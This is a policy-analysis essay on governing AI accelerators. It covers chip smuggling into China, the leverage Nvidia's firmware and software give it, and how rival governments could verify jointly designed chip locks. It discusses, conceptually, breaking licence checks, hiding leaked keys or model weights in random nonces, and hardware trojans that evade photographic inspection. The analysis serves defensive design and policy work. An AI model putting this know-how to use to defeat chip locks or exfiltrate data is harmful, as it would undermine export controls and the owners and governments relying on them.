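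Anyone can read the source code of Java and Linux, whereas most chip firmware is closed. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model can reverse-engineer closed software, and the extra work seems affordable. Forescout, a security company, spent between $1,200 and $2,300 on AI models to confirm 99 flaws in software that connects industrial, medical and other devices to networks. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) explains that automated inspection cost about six times as much where the researchers had only the compiled program. The tool also rediscovered only 33 of 82 known flaws and did worst on errors of logic and design. A mistake in how a chip checks its license could well be such an error.

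The evidence closest to the case of a governed chip comes from *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin et al., 2026), which used AI agents to look for flaws in roots of trust, the small processors or circuits that check a system's firmware when it starts and sign its attestations. One target was Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design for data-center chips. The agents read the code, challenged one another's findings and tried to reproduce each flaw in simulation. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown flaws.

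That figure includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability, such as mounting a physical attack, and experts who judged the same finding agreed only about half the time. But a license check or an attestation would depend on these parts of a chip, which their designers had built for security.

No AI model physically attacked a chip in any of these projects, and there seems to be no published case of one doing so. MacDonald and colleagues worked entirely in simulation. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), agents that searched the firmware of small devices had to ask people to buy and operate the devices, and could not reliably pinpoint flaws without human help. There is no public evidence of AI models breaking the firmware of an Nvidia accelerator.

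So far, the cost of finding a class break has fallen, which makes the lack of a hobbyist community less useful to the defender. If AI models cut the research from $50 million to $5 million, the buyer of 1,000 chips would pay $35,000 per working chip instead of $80,000 and would no longer need anyone to publish a tool. The $20,000 of physical work in the per-chip example would stay the same, so cheaper flaw-finding is another reason to use locks that force an attacker to work on every chip.

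AI models may also make breaks harder to keep secret. In 2026 Google and Anthropic independently found the same flaw in EDK II, the open-source code on which most server makers base their startup firmware. Google's team used it to start an unsigned operating system in a laboratory, according to IlSoftware.it's *Secure Boot, Google e Anthropic scoprono una falla UEFI*. The flaw was 16 or 18 years old, depending on the account. TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II* notes that researchers had tested the same code after an earlier scare and missed the flaw, so the lack of a report had been weak evidence of security even for open-source code that experts had searched.

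If two companies can find the same old flaw in one year, a state that is exploiting a flaw in an AI chip has to worry that someone else will find and publish it. Researchers might not even need the chip, because some of Nvidia's firmware comes with the driver. If this raised the chance that a break becomes public within five years from 20 to 50 percent, five years without a public break would lower the government's estimate that a break exists from 50 percent to 33 percent, instead of 44. But nothing published yet supports a chance as high as 50 percent for AI chips.

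The maker can search for flaws first, and it has the design files, which a smuggler lacks, but one search is not enough. MacDonald and colleagues ran their system five times on the same Caliptra firmware, and 16 of the 25 issues they compared turned up in only one run. An attacker's first search could therefore find a flaw that the maker's last one missed. The results also depend on the model. Of 34 known Caliptra flaws, the system found 10 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the more capable Gemini 4 Argon. The maker can search its firmware again whenever a better model appears and send out a repair, but it cannot change the boot code fixed in chips it has already sold, so that code has to withstand every model released while the chip is still worth unlocking.

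## How much power does the chip maker's software give it?

The owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to install repairs, so the chip maker can pressure him only through other things he needs from the company. An Nvidia spokesperson said in July 2026 that diverted products would get "no service, support, or updates," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. The threat's effect depends on what the chip needs to run and whether Nvidia can withhold it.

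### The software under an AI model

An accelerator needs several layers of software to run a model. Besides the firmware, it needs a driver, which lets the server's operating system use the chip. A compiler turns programs into instructions for the chip, and math libraries supply fast versions of common operations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Networking libraries move data between chips. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing programs that run on its chips, and most AI developers have built their tools around it. Nvidia also supplies fixes when a new kind of model runs slowly or a new server doesn't work properly with the old software.

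Nvidia controls the firmware most tightly. Its newer chips contain a small processor, the GSP, which does work that the driver used to do on the server's main processor. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*, the GSP runs firmware files that come with the driver. On Petrie's reading, the H100 verifies its firmware, so an owner can copy Nvidia's version but can't run his own without Nvidia's signing key.

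The driver is much more open. Nvidia publishes the source code of the kernel modules, the parts of the driver that run inside the operating system, under licenses that let anyone change them. Nvidia's Linux driver documentation explains how to build them, which means the chip doesn't require Nvidia's signature on this code. For Blackwell and later chips, only the open modules work. A reply to Tianxiang in the Nvidia developer forum thread *rpcRmApiFree_GSP* explains that the open modules can't run without the GSP firmware, while the older closed ones can. The owner of a Blackwell chip can therefore rewrite part of the driver but still needs the signed firmware.

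| What the owner needs | What enforces Nvidia's control | What the owner of a diverted chip can do |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | A signature that the chip checks | Copy it, but not change it |
| Driver | License terms for the closed parts | Copy it, and rebuild the open parts |
| Compiler and libraries | License terms | Copy them, or write his own libraries |
| Repairs and advice | Nvidia's choice of customers | Pay a local repair shop |
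| More chips | Nvidia's choice of customers | Buy from another smuggler |

### Running without support

Jensen Huang told Nvidia's shareholders in June 2026 that data centers built from smuggled products are a dead end, because such large systems need "trusted hardware, software, networking, and continuing support," according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). But the same article says that a server with Nvidia's B300 chips sells for about $1 million on China's gray market, nearly double the US list price. Buyers would probably not pay that much for machines they expected to fail. US officials believe that smugglers have brought more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips into China, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.

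The threat to withhold updates is weak because software is easy to copy. Nvidia has to give honest customers a working driver for every new chip it sells, and a smuggler's customer needs only one copy. The driver also keeps working after support ends. Engadget's *How long will your NVIDIA GPU be supported?* explains that Nvidia no longer releases regular updates for several older generations of gaming cards, but their existing drivers still work. Owners of those cards lose optimizations and bug fixes for new games. The owner of an AI cluster with an old driver would similarly miss improvements for new models but could keep running the current ones.

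Nvidia can withhold spare parts and its own engineers more effectively, but Chinese companies have found substitutes for these too. In July 2025, about a dozen firms were repairing banned Nvidia chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One could repair 500 a month and tested them in a room that holds 256 servers. It charged $1,400 to $2,800 per chip, about 5 to 9 percent of the $30,000 price assumed in earlier examples. Another repaired up to 200 a month. At IBM's failure rate of 2 to 5 percent a month, the two could maintain 14,000 to 35,000 chips if every failure needed a workshop repair. Independent shops also salvage parts from dead cards and modify them by hand, according to GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025).

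The largest users rely on their own engineers instead of Nvidia's advice. The Chinese company Moonshot reportedly trained its Kimi K3 model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, partly on Blackwell chips. No single supplier had enough of them, so Moonshot combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers, and its engineers improved the connections between the data centers. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* relays this account from The Information, which cites unnamed sources. If it is accurate, a company without Nvidia's support solved a harder networking problem than most of Nvidia's customers face. A small buyer with a few servers and no specialists would miss the support much more. Companies that rent chips abroad would keep it, because the chips' owner is a legal customer.

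### Why a console maker has more power

A console maker can hurt owners more by banning their consoles from its online service than by ending support. In 2009 Microsoft banned modified Xbox 360 consoles from Xbox Live, and press estimates put the number in the hundreds of thousands. The banned consoles still ran games, but their owners could no longer play against other people online. Those matches depended on Microsoft's service, so owners couldn't replace them by copying a file.

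An AI chip can compute without Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's closest equivalent to Xbox Live is its supply of new chips, which it does use as leverage. In early November 2026 it told cloud companies in Southeast Asia that they could be official partners only if they enrolled their chips in Fleet Intelligence, its tracking tool. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferential access to its chips, and the tool was then still voluntary for everyone else, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). By the end of the month Nvidia had extended the requirement to AI cloud providers everywhere outside the United States. Nvidia therefore got its software installed by controlling who could buy chips, which gives it no leverage over a company that has never bought from it openly.

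### The mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what buyers do with its chips. In February 2021 it released the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for games, with a lock that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners were buying up graphics cards, and Nvidia wanted to leave more for players. According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, the company told reporters that the lock was "not just a driver thing" but a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's startup firmware.

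In March, Nvidia released a test version of its driver, 470.05, to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing program. Two German technology sites found that the RTX 3060 mined at full speed with it. An Nvidia spokesman confirmed that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the mining limiter in some configurations, according to TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*.

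The damage was only partial. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, points out that the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. Some of the limiter's other checks also still worked, including one on the width of the connection between the card and the computer. But Nvidia couldn't undo the mistake, because the limiter relied on the card accepting only software that Nvidia had signed, and Nvidia had signed this driver. It withdrew the file, but people already had copies, and the driver had no expiry date. The signature showed only that the driver came from Nvidia, and the card had no way to check whether Nvidia had since withdrawn it.

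Nvidia could only fix cards it had not yet sold. From mid-May 2021 it shipped RTX 3060 cards that required a later driver with the limiter restored. In May 2022 an outside company, the mining-power marketplace NiceHash, released software that it said restored full speed on most of the limited cards. Ethereum ended mining that September, so miners had only about four months to benefit.

### Making the update a condition of use

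An expiry date would have limited the harm from driver 470.05. CNAS's security module would do something similar for AI chips by blocking outdated firmware. The module can't determine by itself which firmware is current, since an owner can keep the chip offline. The authorizer could therefore write the oldest acceptable firmware version into each expiring license, and the module would compare it with the version on the chip. An owner who refused the update could run the chip only until the current license ran out.

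If a chip refused old firmware, the drivers made to work with that firmware would probably become useless on it too. The GSP firmware comes with the driver, and according to Nvidia's documentation, the open modules must be the same version as the rest of the driver.

Rohlf's doubt about repairing chips that an adversary holds applies "even with online licensing models." Whether he is right depends on where the flaw is. Suppose it is in the code that reports what a chip is computing, and the license check still works. Attackers exploit it for six months before the maker finds out, and the maker takes another month to fix it. With 30-day licenses, a chip could run for up to 45 more days on the permission it already has:

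6 months + 1 month + 1.5 months = 8.5 months, or about 18 percent of a four-year life

If updates were voluntary, the attackers could use the flaw for all four years.

If the flaw is in the license check itself, Rohlf is right, since the attacker can skip the update. The attacker can also store unopened chips and attack them later, because they still contain the old code. A forced update would then protect only chips that leave the factory with the new version.

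Forced updates would also burden honest owners. Operators of large clusters often stay on a driver they have tested, and each forced update would require them to test again. The maker's mistakes would also spread faster. If Nvidia had forced every RTX 3060 owner to install driver 470.05, it would have weakened the limiter on all the cards at once, though the next forced update could have restored it.

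### The 2022 theft

Forced updates make the maker's signing credentials more valuable, because every chip has to accept what the maker signs. In February 2022 a criminal group named Lapsus$, whose members included teenagers, broke into Nvidia's network. It threatened to publish what it had stolen unless Nvidia removed the mining limits from its consumer graphics cards, according to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*.

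The group published two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which Windows uses to confirm that a program comes from Nvidia. Within days, other criminals were using them to sign malware, as several researchers reported in TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware*. Both certificates had expired, and Windows normally rejects programs signed with an expired certificate. But it makes an exception for old software by accepting certificates issued before July 29, 2015, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*, so the stolen certificates still worked. A chip maker that exempted customers with old systems from an update would open a similar gap.

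The theft could have been more serious. The stolen certificates let software pass as Nvidia's on Windows, but press accounts of the leak do not mention the key that Nvidia's chips use to check firmware. With that key, anyone could have written firmware without the limiter, and the cards would have accepted it.

The stolen files may also have been useful for finding flaws. According to Threatpost, the group took one terabyte of data, including hardware schematics, firmware and drivers. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022) reports that Nvidia confirmed only the theft of employee passwords and "some Nvidia proprietary information." Rohlf expects states to steal a chip maker's source code, and this group seems to have obtained comparable material with far fewer resources.

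### Leaving CUDA

Nvidia's strongest hold on Chinese developers may be its CUDA software, because their models and tools depend on it. One researcher estimated that moving an established project to Huawei's Ascend chips would add at least 50 percent to its time and cost, according to a South China Morning Post article relayed in ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026).

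Dependence on CUDA makes Nvidia's chips harder to give up, but it doesn't make smuggled ones harder to use. In the earlier comparison, domestic chips cost $56,000 for one top chip's worth of computing over four years. If switching to them added 50 percent to that whole cost, the total would be $84,000, more than the $72,000 for a locked chip that needs its own attack. Dependence on CUDA could therefore give a Chinese company more reason to break a lock. However, the 50 percent estimate comes from one person, and a company that has rewritten its software once can spread the cost over later projects.

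Chinese companies have made more progress in running finished models on domestic chips than in training new ones. An analyst at the research firm Omdia said in November 2026 that Chinese developers were still training on Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models that suggest they were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the patterns don't show whether the chips were smuggled or rented. Huawei says DeepSeek used Ascend chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, one of DeepSeek's lighter models, and Huawei expects its systems to be widely used for training in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*.

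DeepSeek had already written its own low-level libraries for Nvidia chips, including one for matrix multiplication and one for communication between chips. On September 30, 2026, it released versions of both for Huawei's Ascend chips, with similar programming interfaces so that developers can switch without rewriting all their code. Soon after the release, interest was low. TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* reported that 515 GitHub users had bookmarked the Ascend matrix library, compared with 8,522 for the Nvidia version. Both new libraries also require Huawei's latest chip generation, which few developers have.

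On December 1, DeepSeek published the software it uses to answer customers' requests on Ascend chips. With that software, the median wait for the first word of an answer was 277 milliseconds, against 205 on a competing chip that DeepSeek did not name. Each Ascend chip earned about 37 percent as much per hour as the competing chip at the same prices, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. DeepSeek would therefore need about 2.7 Ascend chips to replace one competing chip, close to the three-to-one ratio assumed earlier for Nvidia's best chips. DeepSeek did not publish what the chips cost to buy or run, so the figures don't show which is cheaper.

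The same software also runs on Nvidia chips that Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* identifies as "SM100," the label Nvidia's compiler uses for Blackwell data-center chips. DeepSeek can therefore move this work between suppliers. The code doesn't prove that DeepSeek owns any Blackwell chips, since the company may rent them abroad or have written the code for other users.

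The failure of earlier alternatives gives some reason to doubt that CUDA will lose its hold. AMD, Intel and a group that included Apple all offered one, and none won over many developers, according to The Daily Upside's *DeepSeek, Huawei Challenge the Software Powering Nvidia’s AI Dominance*. But those developers could keep buying Nvidia chips, which Chinese companies can't count on. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software "already mature" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. But a Huawei researcher and a Chinese developer have complained that the software is unstable and hard to use, according to TechRadar, which also reports that Huawei sends its own engineers to help large customers move their code. Chinese developers who switch would therefore still depend on a chip maker for support, but US export rules couldn't order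 that chip maker to withhold it.

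## Can a rival government trust a lock it did not design?

Console buyers don't ask Microsoft to prove that its lock is harmless, because they risk little if it has a hidden purpose and can pick another console if they dislike it. A government that runs its banks or weapons research on governed AI chips risks much more, so it would want proof that the chips can't send its data abroad, shut down on a rival's command, or restrict its work more tightly than the rival's.

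A rival government that relies on a chip's reports also needs proof that the chip's owner, perhaps with help from his own government, isn't forging them. Console makers only had to satisfy themselves that their locks worked.

### What Beijing asked Nvidia

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator told the company to explain the chip's security risks and submit proof, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's concern as "vulnerabilities and backdoors." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, left open on purpose.

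The regulator published no technical finding about the H20. It pointed out that US lawmakers wanted tracking functions on exported chips, and it claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. When the Chip Security Act reached Congress that May, its supporters said the technology existed, which Nvidia had not publicly confirmed, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A proposal in Washington was therefore enough to make Beijing suspicious of a chip before any law required tracking.

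Nvidia answered the next day that its products have no backdoors for remote access or control (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). In a longer statement, Nvidia argued that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." Good security has several layers so that no one failure can bring down a system, and a kill switch creates a single point of failure.

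The company's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls. Two US agencies each held half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could prevent this. The chip attached a block of data that investigators needed for decryption, and only a 16-bit checksum protected it. Because there were only 65,536 possible checksums, a user could try false blocks until one passed.

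Blaze's attack let a chip's owner escape the government's control without weakening the owner's encryption. Clipper is therefore better evidence for Nvidia's point about trust than for its point about hacking. Few private customers wanted the chip, even though the government had openly announced its access. Nvidia's argument is strongest against a control whose keys belong to one government, and it barely applies to one that both sides design and hold keys to.

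Nvidia's denial could not settle whether its chips have a backdoor. Proving that a chip has none would take the complete design, which Nvidia keeps secret, and evidence that the factory built that design and nothing else.

### What Chinese buyers did

In the weeks before August 12, 2025, Chinese authorities sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The Trump administration had just reversed an effective ban on selling the chip to China. The guidance was strongest for government and national-security work, where a backdoor would do the most harm.

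President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 that December, but Nvidia has sold only small amounts. The New York Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Beijing has been slow to approve purchases, partly because it wants to promote Chinese chips. The H200s also have to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China so that Washington can collect a 25 percent tariff. A suspicious buyer will notice that this route brings every chip within reach of American agencies.

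Some buyers with good reason to fear backdoors bought Nvidia chips anyway. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has deep ties to China's military, bought two H200s in October 2026 for about $123,000 and rented Nvidia computing power under five contracts that year, according to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The two chips were for its management school, so they may never be used for anything sensitive, but Reuters found other institutions close to the defense industry doing the same. The purchasing record is about as consistent with a plan to protect Huawei's sales as with a real fear of backdoors.

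Nvidia has since given Beijing more to worry about. Its 2025 statement contrasted hardware backdoors with "optional software features, controlled by the user." Fleet Intelligence is software that the customer installs, but it is no longer optional for neoclouds outside the United States. Martin reports that Nvidia is also creating a team for national security and global intelligence, and TechRadar quotes Huang calling the protection of US national security a core priority. He was about to testify in Congress and was probably addressing Washington, but Chinese officials can read his words too.

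### An inspector made of hardware

Two rivals could ask a neutral inspector to examine both and report only whether each had kept its promises. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find an inspector that every major power trusts, and propose flexHEG as a substitute. Its guarantee processor would encrypt whatever leaves the AI chip and sign only narrow claims about the chip's work. Guarantee processors on thousands of chips could add up their counts and attest that a model took fewer than an agreed number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model.

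The designers also tried to prevent anyone from disabling the chip from a distance. The circuit that wipes the chip's secrets when someone opens the sealed enclosure would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The guarantee processor could still block a chip that misses a firmware update, which leaves some power with whoever signs the updates.

A hardware inspector is only as trustworthy as the people who built it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers three ways for rivals to agree on one, the quickest of which is to review an existing design. But commercial security features are often tied to the maker's secret systems, and firms rushing to release a chip test it less thoroughly. Open-source projects such as Caliptra avoid the secrecy.

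Publishing a design may not be enough to convince a suspicious government. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency (NSA) planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, was a public method for generating random numbers. It contained two unexplained constants, and anyone who knew a hidden relationship between them could predict its future output. Aarne and Petrie therefore also suggest that rivals design the parts together and justify every choice to one another. They think this matters most for the sealed enclosure, because the science of physical protection is less settled than cryptography.

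If the rivals can't work together, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every chip would carry both processors and lock down if their outputs differed. Neither side alone could then slip in a false report or a hidden message. Aarne and Petrie guess that duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 percent to 10 percent of a chip's price, an extra $1,500 on a $30,000 chip.

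Requiring the two processors' outputs to match solves one problem but makes sabotage easier, because a processor with a hidden trigger could give a wrong answer on command and the mismatch would stop the chip. Encryption also uses random numbers, so the processors would need a way to agree on the same ones. Aarne and Petrie leave these details aside.

They also describe a swap in which each side builds the sealed enclosures for the other side's chips. Each side then has a reason to build them well, and a builder who knows of a secret weakness in an enclosure has no access to the chips inside. They reject the swap for guarantee processors because a flaw in the license mechanism could let the builder restrict its rival's chips.

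### Who signs

The power to license a chip or change its rules belongs to whoever holds the signing keys. Suppose that Washington and Beijing both use governed chips and that each chip needs signed licenses. The number of signatures required decides what each government can do to the other:

| Signatures a chip requires | Who can stop the other side's chips? | Who can free its own chips from the limits? |
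|---|---|---|
| Washington's | Washington | Washington |
| Either Washington's or Beijing's | Nobody | Both |
| Both | Both | Nobody |
| Any two of Washington, Beijing and a neutral party | Either, with the neutral party's help | Either, with the neutral party's help |

Beijing would reject the first arrangement, and the second limits nobody. Aarne and Petrie call the third a mutual veto. They don't expect governments to use it regularly, but it would give a country that is falling behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share technology. The fourth is gentler but needs a neutral party, and the lack of one is what led to flexHEG.

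A veto is more disruptive when it covers updates. If chips must install a jointly signed update every three months, one government could stop every chip on both sides by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie consider extending the old version's life during a dispute, and a baseline set of rules that would serve as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights. To know what they are signing, both governments would also have to compile the published source code into firmware on their own computers and get identical files.

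Some controls leave less room for abuse by whoever runs them. Under a region lock, a chip works only near an authorized landmark server. Whoever runs the servers decides where chips may operate but can't shut down only one company's chips. A government could also issue the licenses for all the chips on its own territory. That would help it against thieves and terrorists but would not reassure a rival that suspects the government itself.

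### Ten kilobytes of noise

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each chip sends out roughly 10 kilobytes of random nonces as part of its license request. Operators may fear that these nonces could hide a leak, and the fear is reasonable. Well-encrypted data looks random, so a rigged security block could send stolen data in place of its nonces, and the owner could not detect the swap with any statistical test. The data would go to the authorizer, which may be the rival government.

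Ten kilobytes is plenty for some secrets. An encryption key takes 32 bytes, so one message could carry about 300 of them. A model is much bigger. Assume that its file is one terabyte and that 10,000 rigged chips each send one message a day:

1 terabyte ÷ (10,000 × 10 kilobytes) = 10,000 days, or about 27 years

But the redundant blocks that make the lock harder to break also widen the channel. At 16 bytes per nonce, 10 kilobytes is enough for only about 600 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes, and at that rate the whole model would leak in less than two years.

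This problem came up in arms control in 1978, when the United States was considering a scheme that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. Digital signatures would have proved that messages from the silos were genuine. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, realized that such signatures could hide extra information, and ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000.

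Petrie proposes blocks that use a license counter instead of random numbers because random-number circuits are hard to check. These blocks would also leave no random numbers in which to hide data. An owner who knows a block's identity number and count can work out in advance what it should send, and refuse to pass on anything else. However, the antifuses that record the count need a high voltage from outside the block. Petrie notes that an attacker might be able to disable this supply, so the design gives a dishonest owner another thing to attack.

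### Does publishing the design help attackers?

Many DRM systems had to rely on secrecy. The lock on DVDs depended on a secret cipher and on secret keys inside every player. In 1999, programmers who had obtained a key from a software player released a program that unlocked the discs. Because Petrie's main design needs only public keys on the chip, a government could publish the whole circuit without helping anyone forge a license. The design of a chip that does attestation can also be public, as long as the chip's private key stays secret.

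Publishing a design helps both reviewers and attackers look for mistakes. Suppose a design has one serious flaw, and a hostile state has a 50 percent chance of finding it if the design is secret and an 80 percent chance if it is public. Suppose also that public review has a 60 percent chance of finding the flaw first, while the maker can still fix it. The state then succeeds against the public design in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 percent of cases, so publishing is safer. If reviewers had only a 25 percent chance of finding the flaw first, the state would succeed in 60 percent of cases, and secrecy would be safer.

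All the benefit in this example comes from review before manufacture. If outsiders later discover a flaw in the permanent parts of the chip, it helps attackers, because nobody can repair it. MacDonald and colleagues ran AI agents on Caliptra and similar projects, and their results show that a search of open code can now be thorough and fairly cheap. But the designers have to commission the search in time and keep the silicon plans open to change until it is done.

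Aarne and Petrie give a different reason for making the system's workings public. In an agreement between states, the most likely cheaters are the members, who will know how the system works even if the public does not. Secrecy would mostly keep out independent experts who might have found a weakness. Aarne and Petrie apply this argument even to factory security, where people usually favor secrecy.

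Their argument does not carry over to export controls, because a smuggler's customer isn't party to any agreement. A secret design forces the customer to do some reverse engineering first. If that costs $10 million, it adds $1,000 to each of 10,000 chips, and the first group to finish can sell the results. Secrecy therefore gives some protection, but not much against a large buyer.

### Does the chip match the drawing?

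Even a perfect published design doesn't prove that the chip in the rack matches it. Someone at the factory could add a few circuits, and the owner would see no difference from outside. The most direct check is to take a finished chip apart, photograph its circuits and compare the pictures with the design. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can only check samples from the same production line as the chips that will be used.

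Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000 and photographing some or all of those in detail. If n chips have a backdoor and the testers pick devices at random at rate p, the chance that they pick at least one bad chip is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. (A footnote in their paper labels this as the chance of picking none, but the result it gives, 63 percent for 1,000 bad chips, is the chance of picking at least one.) The chance varies greatly with what the cheater wants:

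| Altered chips | One device in 1,000 photographed | One in 10,000 photographed | What the cheater could do with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | Copy a secret model out of the protected system |
| 100 | 10% | 1% | Run a forbidden model on a small scale |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | Run it for many users |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 63% | Train a large model |

Sampling protects well against secret training runs but hardly at all against the theft of one model. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 100 altered chips, inspectors would have to destroy about 3 percent of production. For a million chips at $30,000 each, that would cost $900 million, compared with $30 million for destroying one chip in 1,000.

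Aarne and Petrie therefore rely on other obstacles. Representatives of each side would watch the production lines, and a lottery would decide which laboratory tests which chips. Another lottery would assign finished chips to customers, so that a saboteur could not steer a bad batch to a chosen country. To succeed, the saboteur would have to get past all of these, and the photographers would have to miss the sabotaged chips.

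Photographs of a chip may not reveal sabotage. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that someone could sabotage a random-number generator without changing the shape of its wiring or transistors, by altering only the dopants, the traces of other elements that make parts of the silicon conduct. Other researchers later found a way to see such changes with an electron microscope, but inspectors would have to look for them specifically. The random-number generator matters as much to flexHEG's encryption as to Petrie's nonces.

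How much inspectors must check depends on the design. In Petrie's scheme the security blocks are spread over the whole accelerator, so inspectors would need its entire layout, which Nvidia would be unlikely to give a foreign government. A separate guarantee processor is far smaller, and a factory could make it with an older process whose features are easier to photograph. Because it sits between the accelerator and the outside world, it could also block some hidden messages from an unchecked accelerator. But it couldn't prevent the accelerator from failing when a particular pattern of data arrived.

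### Enforcement and agreement

Export enforcement and an agreement between rivals put different demands on a chip:

| | Export enforcement | Agreement between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to trust the mechanism | The exporting government | Both governments |
| Whose chips carry it | Those sold abroad | Both sides' |
| Who holds the signing keys | The exporter or the chip maker | Several states together |
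| Public design | Useful | Necessary |
| Inspections | None where smuggled chips end up | Part of the bargain |
| Result of a secret break | The buyer gets computing power | One side is free and the other is still bound |

An exporter can start with features that chips already have, and it doesn't need a smuggler's customer to believe the lock is fair. But the opinions of honest customers matter, and a cloud company in Malaysia or Germany may also dislike a chip that Washington controls.

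Petrie and colleagues expect the technology to grow out of US export controls and companies' wish to protect their models, and to become international later. The 2025 summons suggests a problem with that order, because a government that first encounters the technology as a tool of American policy will be harder to convince that a later version is neutral, even if engineers from both countries redesign it.

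The last row of the table is the most serious. Suppose an agreement is enforced by rules built into the chips, and one state secretly finds a flaw that frees all of its own chips from those rules. Its rival's chips would still be restricted. If changes need every member's signature, the cheating state could also block a repair. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make such agreements unacceptable to major states. They think an agreement that only requires chips to report would probably be more stable, because a government that catches the other side cheating can stop complying the same day.

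A simplified version of Aarne and Petrie's model shows why speed matters. In this version, the present balance of power has a value of 1, winning an AI race has a value of 1.5, and losing, or a catastrophe during the race, has a value of zero. If the first to break the agreement wins 75 percent of the time, cheating is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, which is better than staying in the agreement. If the race also has more than an 11 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating is worth less than 1. Their fuller model puts this threshold at about 10 percent. If the rival's chips stay locked for a while and the cheater's chance of winning rises to 85 percent, the risk of catastrophe has to exceed about 22 percent to deter cheating.

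The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If a government thinks winning is worth three times the present balance, the danger has to exceed 56 percent even at the original odds. Inspectors cannot measure how much another country's leaders want to win.

### A government that says no

None of these designs helps if a state refuses any foreign control over its computers, even shared control. A state with its own chip factories can also leave the arrangement by making chips without the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie point out that its existing chips would stay bound while new ones gradually replaced them, which would give the other parties time to react. They also raise the idea of spreading chip production so that no bloc can make advanced chips alone. China is spending heavily to make them on its own, and its leaders would probably see the idea as another export control.

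Rival governments have accepted extensive inspection from one another. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived for years beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, where they could count what came out of the gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither country gave the other a way to disable its missiles. The history of arms control therefore offers some evidence that a government would accept chips that report to a rival, but almost none that it would accept chips a rival can disable.
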